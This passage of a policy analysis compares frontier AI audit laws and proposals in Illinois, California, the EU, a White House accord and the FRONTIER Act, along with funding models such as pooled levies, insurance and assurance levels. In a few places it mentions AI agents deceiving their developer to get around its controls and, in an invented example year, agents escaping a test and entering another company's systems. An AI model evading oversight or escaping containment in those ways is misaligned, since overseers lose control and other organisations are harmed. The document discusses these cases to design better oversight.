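| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Developers of very large models with revenue above $500 million | The developer | The developer | Financial interests in each other, pay that depends on the result | Every year |
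| California SB 813 (in force from 2027) | Nobody | The company that wants an assessment | That company, at market rates | Pay that depends on the result, operational or management dependence | No set interval |
| California AB 1405 (registration from 2029) | Nobody | The audited company | The audited company | Ties likely to impair independence, audits of the auditor's own work, staff who recently worked on the subject of the audit | No set interval |
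| New York RAISE Act (in force from 2027) | Nobody | – | – | – | – |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk, with exceptions | The developer | Not specified | The evaluator must be independent | For each new model, and when the case for its safety weakens |
| White House accord (voluntary) | The six companies that signed | The company | Not specified | None specified | Not specified |
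| FRONTIER Act (still a bill) | Large developers | The developer, from a licensed group if the developer is very large | The developer | Conflict rules, details not established | Every year, plus ongoing assessment of very large developers |

### Who has to be assessed

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. These requirements apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates. The bill passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

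The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, protects the model's weights and manages the risks of using it internally. All ten concern catastrophic risk, which the act defines as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model plays one of a few roles, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

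In Illinois, an auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied and how good its internal controls are, but does not have to judge whether the developer's framework is strict enough. If Anthropic again weakened its promise to pause development, it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days, but an auditor could still find full compliance. A developer also has some reason to promise less, because failing to follow its own framework is a violation.

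The federal FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would fill this gap for the largest companies. Republican Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed it on July 23, 2026, with Democrat Lori Trahan among the original cosponsors (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, describes two levels of scrutiny. Large developers would undergo a yearly audit of whether they follow their frameworks. Very large developers would also have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether following the framework would keep catastrophic risk acceptably low. This second duty would apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years.

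The sponsors' earlier draft was stricter. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that it required licensed verifiers to audit every developer with revenue above $500 million twice a year. The bill cut scheduled audits to one a year and raised the revenue threshold for licensed verifiers to $5 billion, although ongoing assessment could make up for the less frequent audits at the largest companies.

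If Congress passes the bill, it could replace the Illinois audit. The bill would override some state laws, and SB 315 already lets developers comply by following federal rules that Illinois officials consider equivalent or stricter, including on independent audits.

New York's RAISE Act does not require audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois and New York laws are otherwise similar. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reporting among the duties the two laws largely share.

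California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on September 9, 2026. Under SB 813, a state agency will recognize qualified auditors as "independent verification organizations", but the final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), explicitly makes using them optional for developers. If someone sues a developer over harm from its AI, the developer can mention an audit in court, though the audit does not settle the case.

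An earlier version of SB 813 would have shielded developers from some lawsuits if they met an accredited organization's standards, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Dropping the shield gives developers less reason to seek an assessment, but also less reason to look for a lenient assessor.

From January 2029, AB 1405 will allow only auditors on a public register to sell or conduct audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law (CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026)). Most of METR's tests of what a model can do would probably not count as such audits, because they don't check legal compliance.

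Connecticut will run a pilot with up to five verification organizations, and DLA Piper (2026) reports that Virginia has ordered a study of the idea.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further on individual models, requiring independent external evaluators to test a signatory's most capable models before release, in addition to the developer's own tests. Signing the Code is one way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, which requires them to assess and reduce the systemic risks of these models.

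The Code exempts a developer from using outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the full process. The second is when the developer searched early for qualified evaluators and could not appoint any, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Both exemptions depend heavily on the developer's own judgment. Because there are so few testers, developers may often be justified in claiming that none was available.

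The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, whose leaders signed it with President Trump on September 29, 2026. The companies committed to internal controls, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent committee of the board (The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*).

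Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no new legal duties (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to the accord, it may make sense to turn these steps into law later. The accord has had at least some influence, since OpenAI cited it when announcing its embedded assessors.

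### Which auditors the rules exclude

Illinois's SB 315 bars an audit if the developer or the auditor has a financial interest in the other, and it bars fees that depend on the audit's result. It does not define "financial interest". If the term covers only shares and similar investments, an auditor could earn most of its income from one developer and still qualify.

Illinois might treat Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic as a financial interest or as ordinary business between two companies. AB 1405 also covers business relationships that would reasonably be expected to impair an auditor's objectivity, so it would probably exclude Accenture if the firm's work for Anthropic counted as an audit under that law.

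AB 1405 also prohibits auditors from checking their own work. For example, a firm that had designed Meta's biosecurity experiments could not then audit them. An auditor also may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the audited company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. SB 315 has no such waiting period. It requires auditors to list the conflicts of interest of everyone involved in the report, but not to remove people who have conflicts.

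Legislators weakened AB 1405's rule on auditors going to work for companies they have audited. Earlier versions would have barred auditors from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit. The final law only bars individuals from seeking, negotiating or accepting one while they are working on the audit, so they could apply as soon as it ends.

Licensed accountants and their firms can follow their own professional rules instead of AB 1405's independence standards. Those rules are well established but were written for financial audits. An accounting firm may know how to manage conflicts of interest but have no one who can judge a test of a model's hacking ability. SB 315 addresses this by requiring experience with people who have technical expertise in the safety of advanced models.

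SB 813 requires the state agency to consider whether a verifier's operations and management are independent of the company it assesses. This requirement does not mention financial independence, but verifiers must ensure that financial relationships do not affect their judgment. They must also report funding changes to the agency and the legislature every year. These reports could reveal that a verifier relies heavily on one developer, but only if they are detailed enough.

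None of the Illinois or California laws limits how much of an auditor's income can come from one client or how many years in a row an auditor can audit the same company. They also don't require random assignment of auditors or repeat checks of their work, which were among the changes that made pollution audits in Gujarat more honest.

The accord requires an "independent" assessor but lets companies decide what that means. OpenAI could choose Gray Swan as its assessor, even though a Gray Swan co-founder chairs the OpenAI board's safety committee. If that committee also oversaw the audits, he would receive Gray Swan's report.

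SB 315 also requires audits to follow generally accepted auditing standards, but there is no settled standard yet for judging the safety of advanced AI. The California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 premature for this reason and warned that a register without clear standards would "breed distrust", according to Citizen Portal. The Transparency Coalition, which supports the bill, replied that registered auditors could build confidence in AI much as audited accounts build confidence in a business. That may take time, since accountants already have detailed rules to apply and AI auditors do not. California must publish its criteria for verifiers by January 1, 2028, the day the Illinois audit requirement begins.

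### What auditors may see and who reads their reports

SB 315 is strongest on access. It entitles auditors to everything they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of the documents the developer publishes. The developer can require auditors to work on its premises and can restrict their note-taking. It cannot refuse them relevant evidence, although it can refuse a tester it invites voluntarily.

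The developer has more control over publication. It has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It may remove trade secrets and information that could endanger security, but it must describe and justify the redactions. SB 315 does not give the auditor a right to publish separately or to comment on the redactions. METR has stronger rights under its voluntary agreement with Anthropic.

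AB 1405 requires auditors to describe what they could not examine and any material gaps in the evidence. These disclosures would help readers judge a reassuring result, but the report goes to the audited company, which does not have to publish it. Under the accord, outside assessors report to a committee of the company's board.

Anthropic has proposed giving evaluators more freedom than SB 315 does. Under its plan, quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an evaluator would publish its own review of a developer's risk report. The evaluator could question the redactions and criticize both the report and the developer's conduct during the review, though confidential details would stay secret.

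If a developer fails to get an audit or breaks its own framework, only the Illinois attorney general can sue. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Even for a company just above the $500 million threshold, a first penalty would be at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. The act would probably influence developers more through bad publicity than through fines, so the developer's control over redactions matters more.

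### A major model released in March

With yearly audits, a new model can go most of a year without being covered by one. Suppose a developer receives its Illinois audit report on January 31, 2029, releases a major model on March 1 and receives its next report on January 31, 2030. The model will have been in use for 336 days before any auditor reports on how the developer handled it. At the recent pace, the lead in AI capabilities would pass from one developer to another six or seven times in that period. The developer then has 30 days to publish, so the public may have to wait until March 2, 366 days after the release.

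The wait could be even longer, because SB 315 requires developers to "annually retain" an auditor but sets no deadline for finishing an audit. A developer that hired an auditor in January of one year and December of the next might still comply, despite the gap of nearly two years.

The table shows what each rule requires between the March release and the following January. Where a rule requires no audit, the table assumes the developer voluntarily got one in January.

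| Rule | New outside assessment before next January? | Other updates |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | No | A transparency report by the release date, changes to the framework within 30 days, regular summaries of risks from internal use |
| California SB 813 | No | None for the developer |
| California AB 1405 | No | None for the developer |
| New York RAISE Act | No | A transparency report |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, unless an exception applies | A report on the new model before release, and later updates |
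| White House accord | Not specified | Not specified |
| FRONTIER Act, if passed | Not by the yearly auditor, but probably by a very large developer's licensed verifier | A model card, a document much like a system card |

In Illinois, the transparency report must summarize the developer's risk assessment of the new model and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The act does not require an outside test before each release, so a developer could truthfully report that no outsider had tested the model. Omitting the test would be a violation if the developer's framework had promised one.

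Developers must report more often on risks from internal use, sending the state a summary of their assessments every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. Officials could learn about a dangerous model from these summaries before its release, but the summaries are confidential, and the developer writes them and need not have an auditor check them first.

Serious incidents do not trigger a new audit either. The act requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The break-in at Hugging Face might not have qualified, because nobody died or was injured and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. OpenAI would have had to report it only if the agents had deceived the company to get around its controls in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

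The EU Code does better in this example because a new model needs its own assessment before release. Signatories must also update the report on an existing model when they have reason to believe their case for its safety no longer holds, for instance after further training or a serious incident. For their most capable models, they must update the report at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model has not changed. However, the exception for similarly safe models could let the March release go ahead without outside testers if the developer judged it no riskier than its predecessor.

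### The developers' part in writing the rules

Some developers support these laws. OpenAI has endorsed basing a national standard on the rules that California, New York and Illinois largely share, which it calls "reverse federalism" (MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*). Its lobbyists also back provisions of the FRONTIER Act, according to a Washington Examiner report that Amuse on X cites. Companies may support the rules because they prefer one set to 50, so their support does not prove that the rules are weak.

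Anthropic has called for stricter rules than any US state has passed. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI models should face mandatory outside tests, as aircraft do, and that the government should be able to block or reverse a release. Under his proposal, the March model would need its own test. But the industry is divided, and several technology trade associations opposed SB 813.

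Critics object that audited companies helped to shape the rules. The clearest example is SB 813, which requires the state's working groups on standards to include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Consumer groups and unions may take part but have no guaranteed place. An earlier version would have given the task to a seven-member commission, with two seats guaranteed for AI businesses and one each for workers and civil society.

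The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, wanted independent experts and academics to write the standards because they could adapt quickly to new technology. Supporters of private verification also argue that legislators understand AI models less well than the people who build them. That is a good reason to consult engineers, and including rival companies in the same group may stop one company from writing standards that suit only itself. But rivals share an interest in cheap, lenient audits. The agency must publish its criteria and report the working groups' findings to the legislature, so outsiders will at least be able to object.

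The accord gives companies more influence because they will meet among themselves to set standards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method.

The FRONTIER Act would give the government more control. Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored SB 813, welcomed the federal bill because it would set one public standard and let officials revoke the license of a verifier whose work proved inadequate (Fathom (2026)). Losing a license could ruin a verification firm, so the threat might discourage lenient reports even though developers choose and pay their verifiers. The threat would work only if officials could detect a bad assessment before a disaster revealed it. Fathom wants the government to have more power to make companies fix problems early.

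Amuse on X worries instead that the rules could protect established companies. If only a few verifiers qualified and each appointment took months, the delays could keep new developers out of the market. Franklin answers that the bill targets only a handful of companies. The $5 billion revenue threshold supports his claim, since a start-up would be far too small to need a licensed verifier. The bill would also require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, to check every year whether there are enough verifiers and whether they are independent.

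Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, argues that private audits alone are not enough and wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models. Under his plan, developers could not choose a lenient reviewer, but a government agency would need enough skilled staff to review each new model before its release.

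## How else could ratings be paid for and kept current?

Illinois and California both let AI developers choose and pay their auditors, and a yearly audit can leave a new model unexamined for most of a year. Pooled funds, public assessors, licensed verifiers and compulsory insurance would each change who pays the auditor or who chooses it. Other proposals would make a finding expire when the facts behind it change.

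### Pooled funds

With a pooled fund, developers pay jointly for assessments and someone else chooses the assessors. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, suggest that each leading company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate this at about $10 million to $50 million per company, based on spending of $19 billion to $100 billion each. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, and assessors would have to stop assessing a company after a set period. Koivula held a fellowship at the Future of Life Institute and Tlaie held one at SaferAI, both of which rate developers.

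An assessor paid this way would no longer risk its next contract by criticizing a developer. But the plan relies on companies joining voluntarily, and a company that disliked its assessors could stop contributing. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, has a similar weakness. Meta put $130 million, meant to last six years, into an irrevocable trust for the board, but the board still needs Meta to add more money.

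*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) draws this lesson from Meta's board and calls for a law that compels companies to pay. It cites the fees that US drug companies pay toward government review of their products, and those that listed companies pay to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises auditors. The second example supports only half of the plan, because listed companies still choose and pay their own auditors.

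In this design, an oversight body decides which assessors qualify, and a separately governed administrator collects the money. Assessors bid for a job by submitting a plan that names the model version, the methods and the evidence they need. A committee with fixed-term members oversees the assignments and compares prices only among bids that meet the technical and security requirements. The developer can object that an assessor has a conflict of interest or lacks a qualification, but it cannot pick a replacement.

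The administrator pays the assessor at agreed milestones, such as handing over the evidence, without needing to see the findings. Nobody earns more for a favorable verdict or for finding more faults. The fund has separate accounts for core assessments, shared methods and new assessors, public reporting, administration, and a protected reserve. The reserve pays for repeat checks, retests and incident reviews, and neither the companies nor the original assessor can veto its use. Like the Gujarat experiment, the plan combines central payment with outside assignment and repeat checks.

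The administrator would become the assessors' most important customer, so an industry or government that gained control of it could influence every assessment at once. To prevent this, Kalkar and colleagues propose published rules, recusals, yearly public audits of the fund and a separate body to approve its budget. These safeguards would make interference easier to notice, though they might not stop a determined government. Most of the institutions in the plan don't exist yet. Some of its authors work for Humane Intelligence and Civitaas Insights, which might bid for this work.

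### Public bodies as assessors

A government could also do the testing itself, as governments do in some other dangerous industries. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing systems in areas such as aviation, finance and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where the risks were severe or uncertain, the information was sensitive and a few companies dominated the market. In nuclear cybersecurity, for instance, public bodies judge the evidence themselves.

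Advanced AI resembles the nuclear industry in several of these respects. Stein and colleagues recommend that governments take part directly in safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. Private firms under public oversight could audit governance and security and test models through the ordinary interface. This division would reserve scarce public staff for work involving the most sensitive secrets. The comparison shows how other industries divide the work but does not measure whether those arrangements prevent more accidents.

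Governments are often slow to hire and cannot easily match the salaries of AI companies. Stein and colleagues estimate very roughly that a large jurisdiction such as the US or the EU might need hundreds of staff. A government that wants to hire that many people can do so, since the UK AI Security Institute reports more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding, according to Brundage and colleagues. A public assessor would not depend on developers' fees, but a change of policy could weaken it, as happened to US bank supervision in 2025.

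### Licensed verifiers that compete for business

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose that governments require developers to buy oversight from licensed private regulators. The government decides what these regulators must achieve, and the regulators compete to find good methods. For example, a government might limit how much a model may help someone build a biological weapon. One regulator might rely on tests before release, while another might monitor how customers use the model.

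This proposal mainly addresses outdated rules, because a private regulator can change its tests faster than a legislature can change a law. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would be one of the companies buying the oversight. The nonprofit Fathom promotes a voluntary version. As described in its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, developers opt in to earn a sign of trust and more legal certainty.

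The Institute for Law & AI considers it a key design flaw that developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers. Competition could then reward leniency, as it seems to have done among credit rating agencies. Supporters can reply that a lenient verifier would risk its license.

That threat works best where officials can measure results often, such as how frequently a chatbot gives dangerous instructions. It is much weaker for rare disasters, because a lenient verifier could collect fees for years before anything went wrong. Hadfield and Freedman themselves accept in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* that private governance cannot replace what only a government can do.

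### Insurers in place of hired auditors

The Institute for Law & AI would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer loses money when it underestimates a risk, so it has a reason to assess the developer accurately.

In a hypothetical example, an insurer covers up to $2 billion of damage and believes there is a 1% chance each year that it will have to pay the full amount, so it expects to pay an average of $20 million a year. If its assessors overlook a weakness that triples that chance, the insurer will pay an average of $60 million a year, $40 million more than it expected. An insurer that finds the weakness can raise the premium or refuse cover until the developer fixes it. A testing firm that overlooked the same weakness might lose nothing unless someone exposed the error.

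Insurers can also have a reason to pay for safety measures that benefit several companies. A blog post from the Institute for Law & AI compares this with fire insurance. A fire-resistant house helps protect the houses around it, and an insurer covering the whole neighborhood takes that into account even if the homeowner does not. An insurer covering several developers might fund research that makes all their models safer. The author has an interest in the idea because he works for an AI insurer, though this doesn't affect whether the argument is sound.

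The incentive weakens once losses exceed what the insurer can pay. If an insurer with $10 billion in capital covers a developer whose model causes $500 billion in damage, it goes bankrupt after paying 2%. Others bear the remaining 98%, so the insurer has little financial reason to consider that share when setting the premium.

AI losses may also come all at once, because a fault in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims on the same day. A house fire usually affects few of an insurer's customers, and premiums from the others cover the claim. Insurers have little past data to estimate how often such a fault might occur, and some have started to exclude AI risks from their policies.

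*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes a government incident database to supply the missing figures. For losses too large for the private market, it recommends a federal backstop modeled on the Price-Anderson Act, which governs liability for US nuclear accidents. A backstop would compensate more victims, but an insurer that expects the government to cover the worst losses has less reason to prevent them.

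Investors could carry some of the risk through catastrophe bonds, as AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* explains. They would put up money in advance and receive regular payments from the developer, but lose some or all of their money if a defined disaster occurred. The bond would add capital that insurers don't have, though it couldn't pay out more than investors had put in.

Another proposal, from Oxford Law Blogs (2025), would make developers partly responsible for each other's catastrophes. They might then form a mutual insurer, owned by its members, and watch one another for dangerous practices. Engineers at rival companies would be well qualified to do this, but companies that shared the cost of an accident might share an interest in playing it down.

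The law would have to specify what kind of insurer counts. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, suggests a requirement that focuses on catastrophic risks and encourages a specialized insurer or a mutual. The requirement would bar developers from using an insurer they own outright, since they would then be choosing their own assessor again. Trout has a tie to the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did not fund the research.

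Brundage and colleagues think insurance is better suited to the everyday risks of using AI than to the deeply uncertain risks of developing the most advanced models. Still, Brundage told Fortune (*Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, 2026) that insurers might insist on audits, as might large businesses that buy AI models. Such pressure would have little effect on a developer that sells nothing to businesses.

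### Four levels of assurance

A better source of money would not settle how thorough an assessment should be or how long anyone should rely on it. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much checking lies behind a conclusion. They call their cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | What auditors examine | How long conclusions hold | Independence safeguards | Rough cost |
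|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system, over a few weeks to a few months | A short time, with no set period | Standard disclosure of conflicts | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems and wider company practices, over several months | No set period, but auditors check that the public version matches the one they tested | Waiting periods for staff who change sides, income from several clients, published terms | $1 million or more |
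| AAL-3, high | All models and any company decision, over several years | Until monitoring detects a material change | No payment from the developer, stricter financial disclosure, an oversight body that sees full reports | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | The whole company and its computing hardware, continuously | As long as continuous checks find no violation | Several independently selected teams, probably with government involvement | Several million dollars a year |

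At AAL-1, auditors mostly believe what the company tells them. They might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, they repeat some of the company's own tests and compare its release records with its policy. They could catch a developer that published only its best results, but not one that hid a training run.

AAL-3 auditors see major training runs and releases as they happen. They also account for the company's computing power, so a large hidden run should show up as missing capacity. They still assume their monitoring tools work. At AAL-4, auditors assume the company may try to deceive them. They make unannounced inspections, use logs that reveal tampering and take sample chips apart. Brundage and colleagues suggest that audits at this level might one day verify a safety agreement between the US and China.

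They recommended AAL-1 for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they thought AAL-3 might be feasible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if significant investment began soon. METR's embedded team at Anthropic has the kind of access to staff and internal records that AAL-2 requires. It falls short of AAL-3, partly because Anthropic withholds its models' architecture.

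The ban on payment by the developer begins only at AAL-3, so a developer could meet both recommendations while still choosing and paying its auditor. Brundage and colleagues want alternatives to this arrangement but do not yet recommend one, because they think there is too little evidence.

### Findings that expire

A finding can become outdated even without a new model release, for example if the developer gives an existing model a new tool, relaxes a filter or sends some customers' requests to a different model. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each certificate to state its conditions, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model. If one of these changed materially, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until someone reviewed it. Certificates could also expire on a fixed date.

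Kalkar and colleagues would also tie a finding to a particular use. A company that went from drafting emails with a model to screening job applicants with it could not rely on the old assessment, because mistakes would have different consequences.

The table shows how expiry could work for four events.

| Event | Findings to reopen | Findings that can usually stand |
|---|---|---|
| Major release | Dangerous abilities and safeguards of the new model | Governance, and results for older models still in use |
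| Jump in capability inside the company | Dangerous abilities, internal monitoring, protection of the weights | Legal structure, whistleblowing policy |
| Changed safety framework | Whether the new policy is adequate and the company follows it | Test results that do not depend on the changed policy |
| Serious incident | The safeguards that failed, similar safeguards elsewhere, the company's response | Findings on unrelated risks |

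Sensitive triggers could leave assessors with no time for anything else, since leading developers release a model about every two months on average, according to Kalkar and colleagues. But if the triggers are too lax, an important change may go unexamined. Developers would also report many of the changes themselves, and a company in a hurry could describe a large change as a small one.

Automated monitoring could catch some of these cases by comparing the public model's behavior with that of the audited version. A fixed end date would limit how long a rating stayed out of date when neither the developer nor the monitoring detected a change. Certificates in aviation and information security already depend on continued compliance, although products in those fields usually change less often than AI models.

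Sometimes a test becomes outdated before the model does. If researchers discover that a standard test misses a kind of deception, every reassuring result from that test should be reviewed. Kalkar and colleagues want assessors to retire methods that fail in this way, but they don't specify how often assessors should check their methods.

### One developer's year

The following example combines the compulsory fund of Kalkar and colleagues with the assurance levels and expiring findings of Brundage and colleagues. The developer and the dates are invented.

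| Month | Event | What is reassessed | By whom | Account | What stays valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Yearly review | Company practices and current models, at AAL-2 | Lead assessor assigned by the fund | Core assessments | All new findings, for up to 12 months |
| March | First major release | Abilities and safeguards of the new model, at AAL-1 | Specialists assigned by the fund | Core assessments | January's findings on governance, security and older models |
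| July | Agents escape a test and enter another company's systems | Containment, internal monitoring, incident response | A panel that took no part in the earlier work | Protected reserve | March's results on biological weapons, January's on legal structure |
| October | Second major release | Abilities and safeguards of the new model, plus the repairs made since July | New specialists for the model, July's panel for the repairs | Core assessments and protected reserve | Unaffected findings from January, March and July |

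In July, as soon as the oversight body learned of the incident, it would mark the January findings on containment and monitoring as under review. A customer or official who looked them up the next day would see the warning, even though the panel might need weeks to explain what had happened. If the same monitoring system protected the public product, the panel would reopen that part of the March results too.

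The panel should not include the January assessor, who might be reluctant to admit having overlooked a weakness. By October, the developer would have changed its monitoring, so the panel would test the repairs and issue a new finding with its own expiry date. The other January findings would still expire on schedule.

The yearly review would cost about $1 million at the low end of the AAL-2 estimate. If the two release tests and the incident review each cost as much as an AAL-1 assessment, they would add $0.9 million to $1.8 million altogether. The total would be $1.9 million to $2.8 million, before the October retest, monitoring and administration. That is 19% to 28% of the $10 million a company would pay at the lower end of Koivula and Tlaie's range. With six releases instead of two, the total would be $3.1 million to $5.2 million.

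On these estimates, a modest levy could pay for frequent assessment, but it would not by itself provide enough qualified people. Assessing the October release would require specialists who were not already busy with another developer's model. The fund could pay some assessors to stay available between releases. A developer that buys one test at a time has little reason to do this.

### What developers still have to supply

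A law can make developers pay without letting them choose the assessor. Smooth access is harder to arrange, because frequent assessment requires unreleased models, internal records and employees who answer questions quickly. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute* gives some of the reasons developers are reluctant to open their systems.

The 2026 paper points out that even access through the ordinary interface can help someone copy a model's abilities, extract its training data or find ways around its safeguards. A leak from an assessor with deeper access could do more damage.

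Better testing tools can help keep ratings current. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Brundage leads, ran a pilot with Google DeepMind in which Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). An assessor can therefore reuse the prompts after the next release. The pilot does not settle how much of the developer's own information the assessor may see.

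Money with no connection to developers is hard to find. AVERI, for example, has accepted donations from current and former non-executive employees of leading AI companies, according to Fortune. A compulsory levy would be steadier than donations, but developers would still provide the money, and a levy based on their capital spending would shrink if they cut that spending.

Continuous assessment would make the relationship between auditors and developers even closer. AAL-3 auditors would spend years with a company and rely on its engineers to explain changes and keep the monitoring connected. An annual assessor would need less help from the developer, but its findings would be older when people used them.
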